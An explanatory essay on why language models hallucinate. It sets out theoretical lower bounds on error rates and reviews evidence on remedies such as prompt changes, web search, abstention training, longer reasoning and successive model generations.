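The British psychologist James Reason gave these errors separate names in his 1990 book *Human Error*. Picking up the wrong box is a slip. The person's plan was right, but she carried it out wrongly, usually because her attention was elsewhere. Forgetting the phone call is a lapse, a failure of memory. Acting on the false belief is a mistake, because she did what she intended but the plan was wrong. Slips are typical of practised work, which people do without thinking about each step, so an expert who makes very few mistakes can still slip.

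Researchers have estimated how often people err in simple tasks. Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors, has compiled dozens of such studies, and in his compilation the error rate for five-digit multiplication is about 1.5 percent. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the American nuclear regulator estimates that control room operators misread a short digital display about 1 time in 1,000 and a dial about 3 times in 1,000. In a written procedure with more than ten steps, it estimates the chance of skipping any given step at about 1 in 100, or 3 in 1,000 if the operator ticks off each step. Many of the handbook's figures are expert judgments rather than measurements. They are also rates per action, so a calculation with 40 steps and a 1 percent error rate at each would go wrong about a third of the time.

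The difference between the two figures for skipped steps is a better clue to the cause than either figure alone, because ticking off steps helps operators who lose their place but not those who learned the wrong procedure.

Some model errors loosely resemble slips and lapses. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may occasionally fail on a question it usually gets right. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, describes "false memorization", in which a model contradicts a fact in its own training data. He compares it to many people's false memory of Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. He argues that such errors are correctable in principle because the model only has to match a finite set of facts it has already seen.

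### Bluffing and confabulation

Bluffing is closer to hallucination than slips and lapses are, because slips and lapses seldom produce a detailed invention. Students who don't know an answer sometimes make one up, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that these answers tend to be specific. For example, a student who has no idea of a date, and knows he is guessing, writes "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn".

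In confabulation, a person invents something and believes it. Neurologists see this in patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. A patient who has spent weeks in hospital may describe yesterday's trip to the office in detail. Healthy people confabulate too, especially about their own reasons. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but when the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position.

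A penalty for wrong answers should make a bluffing student leave more blanks, but it shouldn't make a confabulating patient more careful, because he doesn't know that he is guessing. Models behave a little like both. In the experiment with stated penalties described earlier, Kalai and colleagues found that the models abstained more as the penalty rose, as a bluffer would. But they still guessed far too often, which a student who knew he was bluffing would have avoided. The resemblance is only in behaviour, and it doesn't show that a model believes or pretends anything.

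### Why true training text can produce false statements

Kalai and colleagues also asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and Claude named an investment fund whose initials don't match. The Production Guild of Great Britain would have been a reasonable answer. Fatigue and distraction can't explain these errors, so an explanation has to start with training. In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, and the result is called a base model. The main theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies to the base model and holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

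The theorem compares writing with judging. A base model that wrote only valid statements, in the same proportions as the training text, could also recognise them, because it would give them a higher probability than it gave to errors. Writing valid statements is therefore at least as hard as telling valid from invalid ones. The exact version needs some symbols:

- *X* is a finite set of plausible statements. Each belongs either to *V*, the valid statements (including "I don't know"), or to *E*, the errors. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of statements in *V* and *E*.
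- *p*(*x*) is the probability that a statement drawn from the training text is *x*. The training text contains no errors, so *p*(*E*) = 0.
- *p̂*(*x*) is the probability that the base model writes *x*. Its error rate, err, is *p̂*(*E*), the total probability of all the errors.
- *A* is the set of statements for which *p̂*(*x*) is greater than 1/|*E*|. The model "accepts" these as valid and rejects the rest.
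- err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of items that the model misjudges in an "is it valid?" test. Half the items come from the training text, and half are errors picked at random from *E*.
- δ = |*p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)| is the gap between how often the model writes an accepted statement and how often the training text contains one.

The bound is then

err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The proof is short. Since half the test items are valid and half are errors, twice the misjudgment rate is the share of valid items rejected plus the share of errors accepted:

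2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> = *p*(not *A*) + |*E* ∩ *A*|/|*E*|.

The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it writes accepted errors with total probability at least |*E* ∩ *A*|/|*E*|. It writes rejected statements with total probability at least *p*(not *A*) − δ. Each valid rejected statement has probability at most 1/|*E*|, so together they have total probability at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The other rejected statements are errors. Adding the probabilities of accepted and rejected errors gives the bound.

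Suppose a base model misjudges 10 percent of the test items, there are 1,000 possible errors for every valid statement, and δ is 1 percent. The model's error rate must then be at least 20 − 0.1 − 1 = 18.9 percent.

The bound is useful only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a base model wrote accepted statements too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would make it imitate the training text better, so training would push the probabilities in that direction. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls δ a measure of calibration, though calibration usually means that confidence matches accuracy. A model that abstained much more often than the training text does would have a large δ, even if its stated confidence matched its accuracy exactly.

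### Facts that appear only once

How large err<sub>iiv</sub> is depends on the kind of statement. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern connects people to their birthdays, and having read a million birthdays doesn't help with the next one. For such arbitrary facts, the paper derives a bound from the training data. Let *N* be the number of training examples that answer a question or abstain from answering it, and let *S* be the set of questions that the data answer exactly once. The *singleton rate* is

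sr = |*S*|/*N*.

Suppose the data contain ten birthday statements: four about Einstein, four about Marie Curie, and one about each of two obscure chemists. Two of the four people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20 percent because it is calculated over the ten statements.

The share of singletons is an estimate of how much the data leave out. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, and Kalai and colleagues use the version that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If we remove one of the *N* statements at random, the person it describes will be missing from the rest exactly when that person was a singleton, which happens with probability |*S*|/*N*. So if 20 percent of birthday statements are singletons, about 20 percent of new birthday statements will be about people who don't appear in the training data. A base model that answers as readily as its training text will guess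 their birthdays and be right about 1 time in 365, so it should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

In this argument, the model's errors are about people missing from the data, not about singletons, the people whose birthdays appear there once. A model might correctly reproduce every birthday that appears once and still have an error rate of 20 percent.

With the correction terms, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that with a probability of at least 99 percent

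err ≥ sr − 2/min<sub>*c*</sub>|*E<sub>c</sub>*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *E<sub>c</sub>* is the set of wrong answers to question *c*. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates, so the first correction is about half a percentage point. The second is large for small datasets. With a singleton rate of 20 percent and a million training examples, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8 percent before subtracting δ. With a hundred million it is 18 percent. The paper also describes a method that achieves an error rate close to the singleton rate with δ at zero, so nobody could prove a much higher lower bound for calibrated models in this setting.

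Kalai and colleagues argue that removing false statements from the training text and adding more examples of "I don't know" would not solve hallucination in base models. A likely reason is that a base model learns how often writers abstain, and writers abstain when they themselves lack a fact, not when the model lacks it. An obituary writer, for example, knows the person's birth date and will state it whether or not the model has learned it.

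This work extends a theorem that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the older bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough compared with the number of plausible statements it leaves out. Kalai and Vempala needed an extra assumption about the probabilities of unseen statements to avoid this. *Innovation* also separates the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the claim that it does so at roughly the rate of unseen facts. The first claim is enough to argue that hallucination is inevitable, but a hospital or a law firm would want to know the rate.

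### Testing the theory on small models

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested whether the hallucination rate changes with the quantities in the 2024 bound. They began with very simple models that choose each item based only on the previous one. Each model learned from 10,000 statements listing a film's actors, title, director, genre and year, and the researchers varied the share of facts that appeared only once, called the singleton rate. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The models' miscalibration also rose, which lowers the bound, so a hallucination rate below the singleton rate doesn't contradict the theory.

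The researchers then kept the singleton rate fixed and made the models less calibrated by counting some training examples twice. Doing this with about 6 percent of the examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases.

They repeated the experiment with transformers, the type of model behind chatbots, and made-up biographies. When 28 percent of the facts were singletons, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40 percent in T5-Small, a small model of an older design. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the change. The same change made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced their hallucination, but only by 8 to 10 percent. Current chatbots are much closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40 percent figure is a poor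 guide to what developers could achieve with them.

Miao and Kearns explain the improvement by saying that a model becomes overconfident about the repeated facts and so produces uncertain statements less often. They warn that it may also mention the repeated facts too often. If a model makes fewer false statements because it repeats familiar facts, its output has become less varied, and it still hasn't learned the birthdays it was missing. The experiments are still useful evidence about causes, because the researchers changed the training data and the hallucination rate changed too.

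### Birthdays and letter counting

A model can also err because it isn't suited to the task, even if the training text contains all the information it needs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates this with trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the previous two. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of ..." and "He lost it and was completely out of ..." in the same way, because the previous two words are "out of" in both. If "her mind" is right for one sentence and "his mind" for the other, and the two sentences are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

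The general version of this argument gives a lower bound on err<sub>iiv</sub>. Let *G* be the set of all judges that can be made from models of a given type, and let opt(*G*) be the lowest misjudgment rate of any judge in *G*. Then err<sub>iiv</sub> is at least opt(*G*), so the error rate is at least 2 × opt(*G*) minus the same corrections as before.

Letter counting is a more recent example. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's assistant also failed, with some answers as high as 7. These models receive the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, so the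 difference probably doesn't come from facts that only R1 had read.

A model that gets 20 percent of birthdays wrong and one that gets 20 percent of letter counts wrong have the same error rate, but they need different remedies. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning step by step, so the birthday model has to look it up or abstain. The letter-counting model needs to go through the word one letter at a time, or run a short program that does. A web search is unlikely to help, and abstaining makes little sense when a child can do the task.

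The comparison with human error also fails here, because looking again would have helped a person but not V3, although both gave the same wrong answer. A person who says there are two Ds in "DEEPSEEK" has probably slipped, and will get it right if asked to look again. V3 got it wrong in all ten attempts.

### What the inevitability theorem proves

The pessimistic argument is that nobody can remove hallucination without replacing the kind of system that produces it. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) appears to prove the stronger claim that no computable language model can be free of hallucination.

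They imagine a world with an endless list of questions, *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and a function *f* that gives the one correct answer to each. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from *f*. They then list all the models of some type, at every stage of training, as *h*<sub>0</sub>, *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and so on. They define the correct answer to *s*<sub>0</sub> as something other than what *h*<sub>0</sub> answers, the correct answer to *s*<sub>1</sub> as something other than what *h*<sub>1</sub> answers, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong at every stage of its training, which means it hallucinates.

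The result is stronger if the correct answer to each *s<sub>i</sub>* differs from the answers of all the models from *h*<sub>0</sub> to *h<sub>i</sub>*. Each model *h<sub>k</sub>* is then wrong on *s<sub>k</sub>* and on every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors. The same argument works for any single computable model, so a model can't be guaranteed to remove all its own hallucinations by checking its answers.

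The proof is correct, but it relies on strong assumptions: every question has exactly one correct answer, the model learns about *f* only from examples of questions and answers, and *f* can be any computable function. The theorem therefore shows that for any set of models there is some world in which they all fail, but not that ours is such a world. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but it is hard to see why the answers to real questions would depend on the outputs of a list of models.

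Xu and colleagues also give examples of problems that no current model can always solve, because the work grows too fast. One is to list every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet, which means more than a million strings at *n* = 20. But no person could write out the list for large *n* either, and a model could say that the list is too long. Birthdays and letter counts require almost no computation, so the theorem doesn't explain why models get them wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's abilities, and that it doesn't apply when a model gets information from outside its training examples, such as from a database or a search engine.

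Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, object that a model can err on infinitely many questions and still err very rarely. Suppose a model errs on every question longer than 10,000 words and on no others. It errs on infinitely many questions, but if only one question in a million is that long, its error rate is one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the chance of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes, even in the worlds that Xu and colleagues construct. This requires enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long questions tend to be.

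Suzuki and colleagues prove that a model can hallucinate on infinitely many questions without hallucinating often, but this may require an enormous amount of data. They assume nothing about the structure of language or of the facts, so their guarantee has to hold even if the answer to one question never helps with another. For birthdays, the data would have to include the birthday of nearly everyone people ask about.

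Bowen Xu makes a less convincing objection. He argues that real questions and answers have a limited length, so there are only finitely many, and a model could in theory learn them all. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>80</sup> possible strings of 20 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. He objects more convincingly that the theorem counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer whenever the single correct answer is something else.

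### The cost of never being wrong

If abstaining doesn't count as an error, it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes one that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8. This doesn't contradict the bound for base models, because "I don't know" is far more common in the system's output than in ordinary text, so its δ is large. OpenAI's web summary of the paper says hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain when uncertain.

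Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they reply that a useful model must eventually answer some question it hasn't seen in training, and that their argument then applies to that answer. This is true, but only in the sense that the answer is wrong in some possible world.

The practical objection to the database is that it would be useless for most questions. How much accuracy a system loses by abstaining depends on how well it can distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. In the birthday example, a model that could identify the 20 percent of birthdays missing from its training data would lose only about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy by abstaining on them, since guesses would have been right 1 time in 365. Real models make this distinction less reliably. In the consistency check described earlier, abstaining lowered GPT-5's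 accuracy by seven percentage points because the check also suppressed correct answers.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines theoretically how large a class of questions a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly if it never hallucinates. It connects this to an old problem about separating two sets, such as the computer programs that stop after printing 0 and those that stop after printing 1. Logicians have known for decades that no procedure that always finishes can separate every program in the first set from every program in the second. A system that always responds and never errs must therefore abstain on some of these programs, even though each has a definite answer.

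"Why Language Models Hallucinate" cites work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, and by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues, that found a similar trade-off in text generation. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

Bowen Xu argues that abstention can't be the whole solution because people want models to generalise. A system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to work out 1 × 2 without being told the answer. Yet any system that generalises can be wrong, like Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects to be fed every morning until the day the farmer kills it. A second model trained to catch the errors would have to generalise too, so it could also be wrong.

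This is a good argument against expecting a guarantee, but it doesn't rule out error rates far below current ones. A system can generalise where it has good evidence and abstain elsewhere, and an imperfect detector can still catch most errors. The argument also applies to people, as he says. Doctors generalise from past patients without being certain that the next one will be like them, but some doctors are still better than others.

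### Where human error enters these results

None of the bounds contains a human error rate. Suppose professional biographers, working from memory, get 20 percent of birthdays wrong, and a base model has the same error rate. The matching rates wouldn't show that the model is doing what experts do or will improve as they do. The biographers' error rate affects neither how many birthdays appear only once in the training data nor whether the model abstains when it hasn't read one. If they got only 2 percent wrong, the bound would be the same, so their success wouldn't show that the model's errors are permanent.

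The inevitability theorem also can't show that models' errors are harder to fix than doctors' errors, because it might apply equally to both. It covers anything that computes its answers, including a pocket calculator, and it would cover doctors if human thinking is computable, which philosophers dispute.

Human errors can affect a model in one way, by getting into its training text. The error bounds in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" assume training text without errors, and the paper predicts that real text, which contains misconceptions and half-truths, will produce even higher error rates. This effect depends on how often people's published statements are wrong, which an expert's examination score doesn't measure. To make a model state fewer false birthdays, a developer would have to change the text the model is given, how it is trained, or when it answers.

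## What counts as evidence that errors can be reduced

An error is *fixable* if a specified change lowers its rate, with stated drawbacks, on cases that nobody used to devise the change. The drawbacks can be unanswered questions, omissions, or extra time or money. Nobody can test the claim that a model's errors are fixable without knowing the change, the cases and the drawbacks.

"Better AI" isn't a specified change, because no experiment could test it. "Turn on web search in Claude Opus 4.5" is one.

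The test must use new cases because a developer who reads 25 bad medical notes and writes a rule against each error in them will probably get better notes from those 25 consultations, but perhaps not from any others. Researchers seldom test this way. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a reporting checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only two of which tested their system on data from hospitals or patient groups not involved in developing it.

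When a method reduces errors, the number of right answers it loses also matters, because a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes a false statement. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues ran on GPT-5 removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, but it also removed about 7 right ones and roughly doubled the computing.

An error can also be fixable by one change and not by another.

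### The same error rate with different responses

Suppose two systems each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong. One errs at random, so it has a 10 percent chance of being wrong every time anyone asks it anything. The other always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong and the rest right. A user now asks each question three times and takes the majority answer. The system that errs at random will be wrong if at least two of its three answers are wrong, which happens with probability

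3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

One system's error rate falls from 10 to 2.8 percent. The other has a permanent blind spot and gives the same wrong answer three times, so its error rate stays at 10 percent.

Taking a majority can also increase errors. A system that is wrong 60 percent of the time on one question in six and always right on the others too has an overall error rate of 10 percent. On the hard questions, the majority of three answers is wrong with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 64.8 percent, so the overall error rate rises to 10.8 percent.

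| How the system errs | Error rate, one answer | Error rate, majority of three | Questions on which two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random on every question | 10% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Always on the same tenth | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 60% of the time on one question in six | 10% | 10.8% | 8% |

The order would reverse if the user instead gave the systems a reference sheet with the answers to the blind-spot questions. The system that always fails on those questions would stop making errors. The one that errs at random would still get 10 percent of the other questions wrong, so its overall error rate would fall only to 9 percent.

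If a group of experts also erred on 10 percent of the questions, their error rate would be the same as that of all three systems, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between the remedies. Asking each system every question twice would help, as the last column of the table shows, and would cost far less than recruiting experts.

Real models mix these patterns. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, so taking the majority answer would not have corrected the error. But its guesses at one person's birthday varied, which would at least have given a user who asked twice a reason to doubt them.

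### A study with both kinds of evidence

Asgari and colleagues' study of AI-written consultation notes both compares a model with people and changes how the model works, so it shows what each kind of evidence contributes.

The team used one version of GPT-4 throughout and ran most of its experiments on the same 25 mock consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise.

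Asgari and colleagues took their human error rates from *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco et al., 2022), which reported about 1 error and 4 omissions per human-written note. An older model in the same research made 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions per note. Asgari and colleagues' best prompts seem to do far better than both the humans and the older model. The 25 notes from Experiment 8 had 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in total.

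But those counts leave out minor errors, and nothing suggests that the human figures do. With minor omissions included, the notes from Experiment 8 had 84 omissions, or 3.4 per note, not far below 4. The notes from Experiment 11 had 54, or 2.2 per note.

The team also had clinicians write their own notes from the transcripts. These had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions, so the model did better only on hallucinations. (The study's overall hallucination rate of 1.47 percent is based on 450 notes, which seem to include the 25 written by clinicians, so the rate may include a few human errors.) In the 2024 preprint, Asgari and colleagues wrote that their best set-ups "outperform human annotators", but in the published version they claim only that these set-ups beat previously reported human error rates.

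The comparison with human errors doesn't show whether GPT-4's errors can be reduced, because a new prompt would have the same effect on GPT-4's notes however many errors humans made.

### What changing the prompt did

Between Experiments 3 and 8, the team rewrote the prompt. Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, major omissions from 24 to 10, and minor omissions from 114 to 74.

The fall from 4 to 1 is weak evidence. If the two prompts were equally prone to major hallucinations, each of the five would be as likely to turn up under one prompt as under the other, like five tosses of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1, in either direction, is

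2 × (5 + 1)/2⁵ = 12/32,

or about 38 percent. The paper describes the change as a 75 percent reduction, which sounds much more solid than it is.

The same calculation gives about a 2.4 percent chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10, so the prompt probably did reduce major omissions. The calculation assumes that omissions are independent, so the evidence is weaker if a few long consultations produced most of them.

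Even if the improvement is real, its cause is unclear, because the researchers changed several things at once, despite their own rule of altering one setting at a time. The new prompt dropped the statement that "every decision you take is life or death" and used a different template. It also added instructions to include all important negative findings (such as "no fever") and to mark a problem's status as unknown if the transcript didn't give it.

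In Experiment 5, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. Compared with Experiment 3, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, minor ones rose from 5 to 29, and major omissions roughly doubled, from 24 to 47. A split as uneven as 4 to 25 would arise by chance only about once in 10,000 times. The study's firmest result about hallucinations is therefore that a plausible improvement made them worse. GPT-4 and the human baseline were the same in both experiments, so comparing the model with doctors could not have predicted the increase.

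The best evidence of a reduction comes from another series, in which the model filled in a structured form. Over several revisions of the prompt, from Experiment 6 to 11, major omissions fell from 61 to 0, a drop that chance can't explain, and minor omissions fell from 130 to 54. Hallucinations only fell from 4 to 3.

But the team had used the results from these 25 consultations to decide what to try next. Picking the best of many prompts on the same cases makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose ten prompts are equally good and each produces 4 major hallucinations per 25 notes on average. Any one of them has about a 9 percent chance of producing 1 or none, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61 percent. A team that tried all ten and reported the best would more often than not report a large improvement where there was none. Running the winning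 prompt on 25 new consultations would expose the mistake. Experiment 18 did use consultations from another public collection, but the main paper gives no before-and-after figures for it.

The paper also doesn't report whether the better notes were longer. A note with fewer omissions may take a busy doctor more time to read, which would be one drawback of the improvement.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes clinical notes and supplied the baseline prompts. Two of them reviewed all the doctors' markings. The authors had an interest in showing that their prompts improved, though they also published the experiments that failed.

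### Web search

Tests that switch one thing on or off in the same model avoid several of these problems. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark of questions about law, research, medicine and programming, tested two models with and without web search. The table gives hallucination rates in percent. The programming rate is the share of answers with at least one invented command or function, and the other rates are shares of individual claims.

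| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search cut both averages substantially, but it didn't help everywhere. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming, though both differences are small enough to be chance. A lawyer using GPT-5.2-thinking would still have little reason to expect search to help, despite the lower average.

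The two models started at similar levels, 53.8 and 60.0 percent, but search removed about 16 points from one and 30 from the other. OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* show the opposite pattern for two of its own models. On FActScore, a test that asks for short biographies, browsing cut o3's rate of false claims from 24.2 to 5.7 percent and GPT-5-thinking's from 3.7 to 1.0 percent. Browsing removed about three-quarters of the errors in both models, although o3 started with more than six times the error rate. In neither comparison could the starting level alone have predicted how much search would help.

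Search can also change what a model says as well as whether it is right. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT did, while GPT more often retrieved research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open. Claims from an encyclopedia are easier to support, so some of Claude's larger improvement may come from making safer claims, which would be less useful to someone who wanted the details of a particular paper.

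### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also change the model itself. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The program compares each answer with retrieved documents and gives a score of one if it finds no factual error and zero if it finds any, even a single false sentence in a long answer.

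The researchers trained models from the open Qwen3 family this way, and hallucination in long answers fell by 39.3 percent. On short factual questions, the models learned to say "I don't know" more selectively. They gave 44.4 percent fewer wrong answers to questions about obscure people and things, and 21.7 percent fewer to graduate-level science questions. The researchers report no loss in mathematics, programming or following instructions. One drawback is that users get fewer answers to the short questions, though a user who would have got a wrong answer loses little.

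Whether training reduces errors depends heavily on the scoring rule. Fan and colleagues cite other work from 2025 in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Saying that "more training" will reduce errors is therefore no more specific than saying that "better AI" will.

A model doesn't always need to be more capable to decline questions well. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Fan and colleagues found something similar in a separate test of 350 short questions. Models usually abstained when asked about artworks and papers that the researchers had made up, but tended to guess about real ones that few people have written about.

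### Longer reasoning

Users can often choose how much step-by-step reasoning a model does before it answers. Fan and colleagues varied this setting on the legal questions:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucinated claims | Claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 |
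| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 |

Some reasoning helped GPT-5.2 a lot, but additional reasoning helped unevenly. Raising Claude Opus 4.5's effort from low to high barely changed its share of false claims.

But the number of claims grew, so although the hallucination rate fell slightly, the number of hallucinated claims rose by 19 percent, from about 547 at low effort to about 651 at high effort. These counts cover only the claims that the researchers checked in Claude's answers, at most five per answer, so the increase in the full answers may have been larger. The rate estimates how likely a given sentence is to be false, but the count matters more to a reader who has to remove every false sentence.

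Reasoning reduces hallucinations in some models but not others. Averaged over all four subjects, it lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 58.8 to 53.8 percent, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one (76.8 and 75.8 percent). GPT-5.2 also abstained more with reasoning on, especially on little-known facts, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

### A change tested at a second hospital

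Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, come closest to meeting the requirement of new cases. They asked models to recommend treatment for stroke patients from written case files. In the modified set-up, one model summarised the file, a second then worked through four diagnostic steps from clinical guidelines, and the final answer had to be one of four options, such as clot-dissolving drugs.

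Across six models, the share of cases with a hallucination fell from 33.6 to 20.6 percent on average, and the share with an omission from 38.5 to 24.5 percent. At a second hospital, the new set-up raised the share of cases in which the models chose the right treatment from 59–70 percent to 67–81 percent. Accuracy also improved on difficult published cases.

Yan and colleagues also tested the parts of the remedy separately, which Asgari and colleagues' comparison of Experiments 3 and 8 didn't allow. Restricting the models to four options raised accuracy on treatment by 3.8 points. For the same models and patients, a similar restriction lowered accuracy on a related task, classifying the type of stroke, by 5.1 points.

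The results have some weaknesses. The smaller models used summaries written by DeepSeek-R1, a large model, although these added less than a point to accuracy on treatment. A program marked the free-text answers and may have misread some, which would exaggerate the benefit of multiple choice. The researchers also didn't measure how long the extra steps take, and brain tissue can die with every minute that stroke treatment is delayed.

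### Hallucination rates across generations of models

Most people who say that hallucination is getting better are thinking of successive models. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations, 20.6 percent of GPT-4o's answers contained at least one major false claim, compared with 11.6 percent for gpt-5-main, which OpenAI describes as its successor. For the reasoning models, the rate fell from 22.0 percent for o3 to 4.8 percent for GPT-5-thinking. The newer models also made slightly fewer correct claims per answer (5.9 for gpt-5-main and 6.8 for GPT-4o, 7.2 for GPT-5-thinking and 7.7 for o3), so a small part of the improvement may come from saying less.

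The decline since then has been uneven. Aigazine reports later OpenAI figures in which 7.3 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's answers had a major error, compared with 8.8 percent for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking's rate was 4.8 percent in the earlier test and 7.3 percent in this one, which is a good reason not to treat the two series as a single trend.

In September 2026, an outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis (2026), reported the latest large drop. On its test of factual recall, the hallucination rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including abstentions. If GPT-5.6 Sol got 55 percent of the questions right (a made-up figure), its wrong answers would have been about 41 percent of all responses and GPT-6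 Astra's about 21 percent. Better knowledge would account for only 4 points of that 20-point drop, and a greater willingness to abstain would account for the other 16.

OpenAI's own evidence on GPT-6 Astra is harder to use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors. OpenAI warns that these conversations are much harder than average. They also favour any new model, because they were selected for earlier models' errors, and some errors happen by chance. The system that errs at random would get 90 percent of the questions it missed right if it were asked them again, without any change to the system. If GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models whose errors users flagged, some of its disadvantage comes from how OpenAI chose the conversations.

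OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which the rate fell from 12.2 to 4.2 percent. The benchmark seems to measure false claims about what the model can do, so it shouldn't be included in a trend of factual errors.

Error rates depend heavily on the task. In OpenAI's tests of long answers with browsing, around 1 percent of GPT-5's claims were false. Without internet access, it got 39 percent of scientific citations wrong, according to a researcher quoted in a news article that Human Progress republished. That was about half GPT-4o's error rate.

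Together, these figures are good evidence that hallucination rates have fallen since 2024 on most tests, and by a lot on some, but they don't show why. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in its training text, size, later training, reasoning time and readiness to abstain, and any of these might explain a lower rate. Fan and colleagues found that larger models within the GPT-5 family hallucinated less (85.1 percent for the smallest, 71.8 percent for the largest), but even models in one family may differ in more than size.

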